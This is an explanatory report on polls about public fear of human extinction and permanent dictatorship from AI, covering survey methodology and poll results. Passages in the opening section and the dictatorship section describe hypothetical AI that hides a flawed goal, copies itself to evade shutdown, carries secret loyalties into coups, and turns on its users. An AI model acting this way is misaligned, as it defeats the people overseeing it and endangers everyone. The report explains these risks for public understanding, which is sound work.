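# Public opinion on extinction and permanent dictatorship from AI, and how informed it is

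## What the fears are, how polls measure them, and what makes an opinion informed

Public opinion on extreme AI risk is what ordinary people, as distinct from AI researchers and officials, believe about the worst things advanced AI could lead to, and what they want governments and companies to do about them. The two most extreme outcomes are human extinction and permanent dictatorship. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Permanent dictatorship is rule by one person or group that AI makes so secure that no revolt, election, succession or outside pressure can end it. Campaigners and politicians quote polls on such subjects to claim that a policy has democratic legitimacy, meaning that it has a claim to be accepted because of how the people it governs took part in it or authorised it. How far a poll supports that claim depends on what its respondents had in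 mind when they answered.

The usual argument for extinction risk is that humans could lose control of powerful AI systems, becoming unable to correct them or shut them down. Several companies want to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it pursuing a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Developers notice and fix this fault in a weak system, but a system that plans better than they do could work out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. It could then hide the fault, copy itself onto unsupervised machines, and acquire money and equipment. It could kill humans, even without hating them, to use the land and energy they depend on or to remove the only group able to switch it off. People who reject the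 argument usually reject a particular step, doubting, for instance, that anyone will build such systems or that developers would miss so large a fault.

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders. Some writers expect AI to end that dependence by doing the work of a security force and watching a whole population at once. No one's desertion could bring down such a regime, and it could outlast its founder. Concentration of power is a broader worry that control over decisive AI systems could pass to a few people, companies or governments, whether or not a dictatorship follows.

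### From answers to a percentage

A pollster questions perhaps a thousand people and uses their answers to estimate what everyone would have said. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how those people were chosen. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, often the postal service's file of home addresses in the United States. For an opt-in panel, the pollster recruits people who volunteer to take surveys, often for a reward, and later weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

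Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a test of the difference in accuracy. In the summer of 2021, researchers gave one questionnaire to 29,937 US adults from three panels of each kind and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly government statistics on matters such as voting and health. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, partly because of careless respondents. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of it. People selected at random can still decline to take part, and those who agree to join a panel tend to be politically engaged. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer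 Serve as the Heuristic* that a probability sample is no longer a reliable sign of an accurate survey. The dispute is hard to settle directly for polls about fear of extinction, because there is no official count to check them against.

Most research on AI opinion uses weaker samples. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that 18% of 112 studies used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. They also describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented.

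Weighting corrects for groups that are overrepresented or underrepresented among a survey's respondents. In a March 2025 wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, college graduates made up 51.8% of respondents but only 35.9% of the population the survey was meant to represent (*Annenberg Institutions of Democracy Panel March 2025 Judicial Study Methodology Report*, 2025). Weighting reduced their share to 37.7%. People over 55 with no more than a high-school education were 5.9% of respondents before weighting and 14.4% after, so each counted, on average, as about two and a half people. If the people in a group who answered differ from those who did not, weighting multiplies the error.

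Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers swing the total. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. For a sample of n people with weights w, a common formula is

deff = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

If all respondents have equal weights, the result is 1. If half the sample has a weight of 1.5 and half a weight of 0.5, the result is 1.25, so the pollster needs 25% more interviews to match the precision of an unweighted random sample.

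The margin of error puts this together. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of a probability-based survey of 1,330 US adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, with a design effect of 1.68. For a 95% margin the calculation is

1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.25 / 1,330) ≈ 0.035, or ±3.5 percentage points

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when the public splits evenly, which is where the margin is widest. Dividing by the sample size and taking the square root gives the typical distance between sample and population, and multiplying by 1.96 widens that distance to cover 95 samples in 100. Without the design effect of 1.68, the margin would be only 2.7 points. With it, the 1,330 respondents provide as much information as about 790 people in a simple random sample. In this survey 65% said that the government had done too little to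 regulate AI, so the figure for all US adults is probably between 62% and 68%, if sampling error is the only source of error. The survey included only 115 independents. If the same design effect applies to them, their margin is about 12 points, and the gap between the 72% of independents and the 77% of Democrats who gave that answer could easily be due to chance.

Polls can be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides from a US public-policy research association, separates sampling error from coverage error (people missing from the list), non-response error (people who decline differing from those who answer) and adjustment error (weights that correct badly). Leading questions can also bias the answers. A perfectly random poll of a million people would have a margin of sampling error of a tenth of a point, but could still be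 twenty points out if its question was leading. According to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, nobody can measure a poll's overall margin of error, and the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls. Some firms publish a "credibility interval" for opt-in polls instead, which looks the same but rests on assumptions that are difficult to check.

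### Whether there was an opinion to measure

These calculations assume that respondents had an opinion before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted this. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave to University of Michigan interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

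If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have matched less well after four years than after two, but they matched equally well. The only plausible explanation Converse could find was that some people's opinions never moved and the rest answered at random each time. This model fit almost perfectly on a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, where he put the group with real views at under 20% of the electorate. Applied to the typical question, the same model gives a group of about 30%, since the other 70% would match half the time by chance, adding 35 points for a total of 65%. The random answers are called non-attitudes, given on the spot by people who held no view before being asked.

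Later researchers attributed unstable answers to vague questions, which people with steady views will answer differently from one time to the next. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviewed this dispute. Smith thought both sides had drawn too sharp a line between real opinions and non-attitudes, because the difference is one of degree. He still found good evidence that surveys record opinions from people who don't have them. When a 1978 survey asked people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, 4.7% said "don't know" if the interviewer did not mention that option and 22.4% if the interviewer did.

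John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) attributes unsteady answers to people's mixed views, rather than to a lack of opinion or to measurement error. In this account, most people have reasons for favouring each side of an issue, which the paper calls "considerations". When asked a question, they average whichever considerations come to mind, and recent thoughts, including those the questionnaire has just prompted, come to mind more readily. In May, one respondent, a teacher, emphatically called for more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, about three quarters showed some conflict over the issues put to them. Zaller's book of the same year, *The Nature and Origins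 of Mass Opinion*, expanded the idea into a theory of how political messages reach the public.

This theory seems to fit opinion about AI well. In the 2026 Annenberg survey, 32% of respondents expected AI's effects on the United States to be equally positive and negative, and Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, conclude that many people's views are mixed or even inconsistent. Someone may remember both a useful chatbot and a film about killer machines, and a question containing the word "extinction" will bring to mind the film rather than the chatbot.

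Random answers of the kind Converse described pull the result of a two-way question towards 50%. If 80% of a sample choose one side, at most 40% can have answered at random, because half of those would have chosen the other side, which only 20% did. A large majority is therefore evidence against widespread non-attitudes. It is much weaker evidence against Zaller and Feldman's account, in which a question can bring the same consideration to nearly everyone's mind and push their answers in the same direction.

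### Three tests of an informed opinion

An opinion is informed if it rests on relevant facts, fits the person's other beliefs, and survives further information and argument. An opinion can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

Knowledge is the most obvious part of an informed opinion, but people often hold opinions without it. Smith cites a Gallup survey from the 1970s in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, while 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced. Those who thought a balanced budget very important were less likely to know about the deficit (65%) than those who thought it unimportant (85%). For AI, it is hard even to decide which facts are relevant. Someone can know how a language model works without ever having considered whether its owners could lose control of it. Surveys also tend to ask people to rate their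 own knowledge instead of testing it.

Coherence is how well a view fits with the rest of what a person believes. Converse called this "constraint" and measured it by how well one opinion predicts another. Of the Annenberg respondents who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% said the government had regulated it too little, which fits that expectation, but 12% said too much. Some of that 12% may distrust government enough to hold both views consistently, and others may have answered without much thought; the percentages don't show how many did either. People can also get a coherent set of views from others. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, looked at the best-informed quarter of a sample of US voters in 2008 and found that 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest.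 No obvious logic connects taxes with abortion. He suspected that many people had adopted the whole set of positions from their party by following elite cues, which are signals from a party, leader or expert that people use instead of working out a position themselves.

Converse tested whether opinions were stable by asking people the same questions again. A more demanding test gives people something to think about in between, as in a deliberative poll, where researchers survey a random sample before and after its members receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue and question experts. An opinion that changes during the briefings was not yet informed, though the one that replaces it may be. But a dogmatist who ignores every argument also passes this test, so stability is a sign of an informed opinion only in someone who has taken the arguments in.

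Comparing the public's answers with expert opinion is a good test of whether people are informed when experts agree, as they do that smoking causes cancer, but experts disagree about extinction from AI. Some researchers consider it a serious possibility within decades, and others regard it as a distraction. A respondent who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both find distinguished researchers who support them, so a pollster who marked either answer wrong would be taking a side. There are no past cases from which to work out the right answer. Polls also ask questions on which a computer scientist's opinion counts no more than anyone else's, such as how much risk is worth running for better medicine and who should decide.

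Two readings of the AI polls follow from these theories. The first is that most people have thought about advanced AI, have settled on the view that it is dangerous and want governments to restrain it. If so, differently worded questions should give similar results, the same people should give similar answers months later, and their views should change little when they hear opposing arguments. The second is that people hear an alarming word in the question and agree that the thing sounds alarming, but give it little further thought. In that case, the results should shift with the wording, recent news and whatever a trusted politician last said. Salience, how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, should also be low, and few people would change their vote over AI. Both readings could be partly true, since a person may be firmly uneasy about AI but have no view, until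 asked, on the probability that it causes human extinction.

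## How many people fear that AI could end humanity

Almost all polls with a direct question about extinction from AI are American, and in autumn 2026 their headline figures ranged from 33% to 73% within about a month. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, a poll by the London firm Public First for the news site Politico had found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*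 (2026).

Polling on the subject grew quickly in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result for a question the firm has since repeated: 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. That May, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the YouGov figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) shows that concern had risen well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives.

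Quotation marks in the table show a pollster's exact words, and the rest of each question is a paraphrase. All respondents were US adults.

| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | Opt-in panel, 20,810 | How concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very 19%, somewhat 27%, not very 23%, not at all 17%, not sure 13% |
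| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Online | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | Yes 61% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | Opt-in panel, 1,989 | As in April 2023 | Very 18%, somewhat 25%, not very 24%, not at all 23%, not sure 11% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | YouGov | Opt-in panel, 1,110 | As in April 2023 | Very or somewhat 36% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Opt-in panel | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Concerned: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
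| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First | Online, 2,064 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Usually random telephone numbers | How concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
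| 9 to 13 October 2026 | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Probability panel, 2,545 | How high the risk is that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | High 33% |

### Why the autumn 2026 figures differ

Each of these percentages is the share of people whose answers passed a threshold, and different pollsters set different thresholds. None of the percentages is the public's estimate of the chance of extinction.

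Quinnipiac's 73% has the lowest threshold, because the question asked how concerned people were, and nearly half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely, as many airline passengers are about a crash. The question also asked about a possible threat to human survival, which might not end in extinction. Some people will take "how concerned are you" to mean how much they worry, which depends partly on how likely they think the event is. Others will take it to mean how bad the event would be, so someone who thinks AI will almost certainly never kill everyone can honestly answer "very concerned".

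Public First instead asked how large the risk is. The 63% includes everyone who called it "moderate" (26%), "significant" (20%) or "almost certain" (17%). Without those who chose "moderate", the figure is 37%.

Ipsos also asked about the size of the risk, and the 33% counts only answers from the top of its scale. 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese news report on the *Washington Post*'s account of the poll, describes them as people who considered the risk high or very high. Someone who told Public First that the risk was moderate would probably not be counted.

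Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction could answer all three polls consistently and be counted in the 73% and the 63% but not in the 37% or the 33%. They could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is terrible. They might also tell Public First that the risk was moderate, and Ipsos that it was not high.

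The polls agree more closely when their thresholds are similar. Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group was 38%, Public First's top two categories came to 37%, and the ABC figure was 33%. The gap between the highest and lowest headline figures shrinks from 40 points to 5, which differences in wording, dates and recruitment could easily explain. The match may be partly luck, since strong concern is different from a high estimate of risk and nobody asked the same people all three questions. But it suggests that Americans did not become much calmer between September and October, even though the headline figures alone might give that impression.

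Even the 33% do not necessarily think extinction is more likely than not. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, warned of a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most people would call a 10% chance of everyone dying a high risk, even though survival would still be much more likely. Asking whether extinction is likely sets a higher threshold, and 27% of registered voters said it was likely in a poll reported by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

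The 17% in Public First's poll who chose "almost certain" are harder to interpret, because the poll can't separate those who meant it from those who didn't. If they all meant it, about one American in six expects AI to destroy humanity, a more pessimistic view than that of many researchers who publicly warn about the danger. Some probably did mean it, but others may have picked the most alarming option to express dislike of AI or distrust of the companies that make it, and online samples always include a few people who click without reading.

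The size of a risk also depends on the period it covers, and several of these questions set no deadline. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end, from any cause, within the next thousand years. Someone thinking on that time scale could see a substantial risk from AI and still expect nothing to happen in their lifetime. Rethink Priorities (2023) avoided this problem by asking about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

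### What has changed since 2023

Comparing polls that asked different questions doesn't show how opinion has changed. Going from Reuters/Ipsos in 2023 (61%) to Public First in 2026 (63%) suggests almost no change, while going from YouGov in 2023 (46%) to Quinnipiac in 2026 (73%) suggests a rise of 27 points. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such data on AI is rare.

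YouGov's question is the best available series on extinction. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November and 36% at the end of 2024, so the fear receded for a year and a half after ChatGPT became famous. Sampling error probably does not explain the fall. YouGov (2025) gave a margin of 3.9 points for a later AI survey of 1,122 people, which implies about 2.9 points for the 1,989 people in the November 2023 sample. For the difference between that sample and the one from late 2024, the margin is then

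√(2.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 4.9 points

The fall between them was 7 points, but the earlier fall from 46% to 43% is small enough to be chance. Such margins are only a rough guide for an opt-in panel, for the reasons the American pollsters' association gives.

The figure had begun to rise by mid-2025, when YouGov reported that more Americans were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race than in March of that year. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about 30% of US adults, their shift alone would add nearly 6 points to the national figure. With moderates still at their 2023 level, national concern would be around 51%. That is perhaps 15 points above the low of late 2024 but only about 5 above the 46% of spring 2023, which suggests that most of the recent rise has been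 a recovery from a dip. This estimate is rough, and a large change among moderates would alter it.

In a longer series on AI in general, the largest increase came earlier. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
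|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within 2 points of its 2023 level since. Most of the increase seems to have come from people with mixed feelings, whose share fell by 10 points that year, while the excited group shrank by 5. YouGov first asked its extinction question in April 2023, so its polls cannot show whether fear of extinction jumped too.

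YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In the first year, 5% picked robots or artificial intelligence. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden rise in 2023, after six years of tracking.

The evidence for a sharp change in general opinion during 2026 is weaker, despite that summer's alarming news. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster described as little changed since March. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it began asking in March. Its September sample was 1,277 people, and if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 4 points.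 Neither question mentions extinction, and people could grow more afraid of an eventual catastrophe without changing their view of AI in daily life.

### Extinction next to other harms

The ABC poll is useful here because Ipsos asked the same people to rate several risks on the same scale. Extinction came last of the five that ABC reported:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
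|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

This order makes sense if people are estimating likelihood, since AI systems have already hacked into companies and extinction would be unprecedented. If respondents were simply choosing the worst answer to every question about AI, about as many would see a high risk of extinction as of hacking. The 40-point gap is some evidence that they tell the risks apart.

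Another result from the same poll raises doubts about how literally to take the answers. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, almost the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Yet half called AI good for them personally, and easing everyday tasks is much of what people already use it for. Some respondents may have thought the question meant a large improvement for everyone. Others may have rated AI's benefits lower and its dangers higher because they dislike AI in general.

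When people are asked about technology in general, extinction similarly worries fewer of them than other harms do. YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens in February and March 2026 and reported that 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Over 80% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and on personal privacy, 79% about its effects on children's development and 76% about its effects on government surveillance. The 41% could include people thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so it does not belong in the series on AI.

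AI also ranks low among possible causes of extinction. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. When YouGov reported results from several Western countries, between 9% and 16% of people in each included robots or AI. These shares are consistent with the larger figures for concern, since people could choose only three causes but may worry about more. In the 2023 survey that YouGov reported, about seven in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. A campaigner who quotes the share of people concerned about AI should probably mention that more people worry about other ways humanity could end.

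The questions also do not specify how AI would cause extinction. The usual expert argument is that humans could lose control of AI, but a respondent might be thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus or a general who gives it command of missiles. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried about people misusing them. The 73% therefore cannot be read as the share of people who accept the loss-of-control argument, since many of them may be more afraid of what other people will do with AI.

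### Age, sex and country

Public First found concern about the destruction of humanity across age groups and among both men and women. More detailed results by age mostly come from questions about AI in general. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 and over. Among people under 50, 67% also saw a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions without AI, compared with 62% of the public as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found in June that young adults were becoming more worried about AI in daily life and less excited by it. But young people who dislike AI may be worried about getting their first job rather than about human extinction.

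Women seem slightly more worried about AI than men. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies psychology and decision-making, compared 16 concerns about AI and tested which personal characteristics predicted a higher overall concern score. Only being a woman and being spiritual had a noticeable effect, and both effects were very modest. All the characteristics together explained 8% of the variance in scores, so using them to guess a stranger's score would reduce the average error by only about 4% compared with guessing the overall mean (√0.92 ≈ 0.96). The score covers many worries besides extinction, so the difference between the sexes could be larger on that question.

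There is much less polling outside the United States. In each country in YouGov's Western comparison, between 9% and 16% of people put AI among their top three causes of extinction, although people in the English-speaking countries were more negative about AI in general than western Europeans. Nuclear war came first in every country, with between 53% and 65%. Britain's long polling series makes it the best-documented country after the United States, but respondents chose from a list of causes, so the results cannot be compared with Quinnipiac's 73% or ABC's 33%.

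There seems to be no comparable published survey question for China or India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. Claims that "the public" fears extinction from AI therefore rest on evidence from a few rich Western countries, mainly the United States.

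## What people think about AI, dictatorship and concentrated power

Pollsters have asked about extinction from AI many times since 2023, but no published poll seems to have asked about permanent dictatorship. For example, the five risks that ABC News reported from its October 2026 survey include extinction and inequality, but not a government that nobody could remove. The evidence on this fear is therefore indirect and comes from questions about surveillance, the power of technology companies and whether AI itself should govern. Each covers only part of what people who warn about permanent dictatorship mean.

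### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Even the most successful totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of people's lives, have rarely lasted more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Caplan says this is mainly because foreign armies defeated them or a new leader relaxed the system. He described succession as a dilemma in a 2005 post on the blog Econlib. A regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it, so it has an interest in shielding future leaders from foreign ideas, but a regime that shuts out the rest of the world falls behind its rivals. He concluded that the developments to fear most were any technology that solved the succession problem and, in politics, a move towards world government, which would leave no rivals.

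The argument is that AI could solve these problems for a dictator and end the dictator's need for other people's cooperation. The first step is surveillance. If one officer can keep track of 50 people, a ruler needs a million officers to watch 50 million, and then needs somebody to watch the officers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and warns that digital authoritarianism is spreading even in the United States and western Europe. This is the least speculative step, since governments already use AI for surveillance.

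A ruler who knows who the opponents are still needs people to arrest them, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. This could begin without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which takes priority, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order.

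Forethought also describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company orders its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Eventually an army buys robots that pass every security test but will join a coup. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into the army's machines. They might not need to control most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

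Ordinary people also have some power over a ruler because the economy depends on their work. A general strike stops production and tax revenue, but it would do the ruler little harm if AI and robots did most of the work. Forethought points out that the ruler could even replace the allies who helped with the coup with AI, which would remove the usual threat of being overthrown by insiders.

Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI could also help a regime survive succession and foreign enemies. A regime could write its ideology and aims into an AI system that outlives the regime's founder. AI could also give one country such a large military and economic lead that no other country could challenge it. A coup there might then spread to the whole world. Clare connects this outcome with what the philosopher Toby Ord calls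 an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". Ord counts it as an existential risk, alongside extinction, because future generations would lose any chance of a good future under a regime they had never consented to.

### Why many people doubt it

Even people who take this scenario seriously tend to consider it unlikely. Clare describes it as a low-probability risk, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of seizing a great power, and then a 30% chance at each of three further steps: overcoming rival states, ending resistance at home and solving the succession problem. The chance of all four is

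0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

These numbers are invented, and they assume that success at one step is little help with the next. Forethought's argument suggests that it would help a lot, because a group with sole access to superhuman AI could use it for strategy, weapons and propaganda at the same time. If the first step had a 30% chance and each later step 80%, the chance of succeeding at every step would be about 15%. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one group could gain a big enough lead in AI to succeed at every step. Rival governments, courts and opposition groups could use AI too, and a lead of a few months might not be enough to overcome them.

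Forethought's scenarios also require AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, and experts disagree about whether and when anyone will build it. Forethought believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them begins now. For instance, it recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that auditors search models for hidden loyalties.

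The AI might also stop obeying the people using it. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters who rely on AI to seize power can't easily use humans to keep it in check, which makes it easy for the AI to take power for itself. The result would then be loss of control to the AI rather than a human dictatorship. Forethought accepts that some coups might succeed only until the AI systems turned on the people who used them.

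### The Clearer Thinking study

The Clearer Thinking study of October 2025 comes closest to measuring this fear. According to *Study Report*, by Travis M., the organisation recruited 403 Americans through its own online platform and showed them 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). AI used for authoritarian control came third, behind misinformation and scams. The table shows the concerns most closely related to dictatorship, with paraphrased definitions.

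| Rank of 16 | Concern | What participants read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or other powerful bodies use AI to watch and manipulate people and suppress their freedoms on a massive scale |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few people, companies or governments gain too much control over society by monopolising advanced AI |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Weapons find and kill people without meaningful human oversight |
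| 7 | Ceding control | AI runs more and more of society, so humans have less say in decisions and in the future |
| 13 | Superintelligence | A hypothetical AI far surpasses humans at everything and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully |

Participants' mean rating was above 2, "somewhat concerned", for 15 of the 16 concerns. The exception was the possibility that AI itself might suffer. When Travis M. averaged each person's 16 ratings, the median was 2.63. The margins of error for the top three concerns did not overlap with those of any concern ranked fifth or lower, so authoritarian control probably worries people more than concentration of power does. Most of the other concerns had similar mean ratings, and their order could easily change if the study were repeated.

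People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the others. The correlation between pairs of concerns averaged 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high rating for authoritarian control could therefore partly reflect general unease about AI. The ranking of the concerns is better evidence than the ratings, because everyone rated all 16 concerns and general unease would raise all of a person's ratings.

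But the ranking depends on how Clearer Thinking described each concern. Authoritarian control covers things governments already do, and its longer description included a real arrest in China after facial recognition picked someone out in a full stadium, whereas Clearer Thinking began its definition of superintelligence by calling it hypothetical. Familiarity can't fully explain the ranking, because low-quality AI content is already widespread but came fourteenth. People may be rating both how real a problem seems and how much harm it does.

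None of the 16 definitions covers permanence, so someone extremely concerned about authoritarian control may be thinking of cameras in Chinese cities, or of a president who will leave office in a few years. The longer description of superintelligence came closest to the idea of a permanent world dictatorship. It included the possibility that one person could control such a system and, through it, the entire world. Only half the participants saw that description, and it was mainly about whether humans could control superintelligence at all.

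The study randomly assigned 200 people to read only the short definitions and 203 to read the longer descriptions as well. Those who read more were 0.14 points more concerned on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concluded that the extra information made no difference, but the study was too small to establish that. A quarter of participants averaged 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if the averages followed a bell curve. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then

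1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18

The true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points, which is nearly a third of a step on the scale. The experiment also had no neutral version. Even the short definition of authoritarian control mentioned the suppression of freedoms on a massive scale, so both groups had read something alarming before they answered.

Concern about authoritarian control was not noticeably related to politics. More conservative participants were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, but Travis M. found no link between conservatism and any of the other 14 concerns. In the ABC survey, 66% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. Conservatives and progressives who worry about authoritarian control may fear different people gaining it.

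### Companies, governments and the people who use AI

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Harm by humans includes terrorism as well as abuse by rulers, so the poll doesn't measure how many people were thinking of a dictator.

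A Quinnipiac professor commented that Americans were "much more worried" about harmful people than about AI agents. The poll doesn't support the word "much", because it measured how many people worry more about each danger, not how much more they worry. Someone who is terrified of both but slightly more afraid of humans counts the same as someone who fears only humans. The poll also treats the two dangers as separate, though both could occur if plotters used AI agents to seize power and then lost control of them.

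Americans have little faith in the people who run AI companies. In the same poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, another 29% had not much and only 3% had a lot. In May 2026, CBS News asked why companies were encouraging people to use AI. Its report, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, says that big majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances or simplify everyday tasks, so many people must have accepted both kinds of motive. Wanting "more power" could mean wanting to crush competitors or to control the government, for example, and only the second has much to do with dictatorship.

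Two-thirds of people in the CBS poll doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, so distrust of companies doesn't always come with trust in government. Fox News has asked voters which of the two is the greater threat to the country's future. In June 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government, according to its article *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% chose Big Tech.

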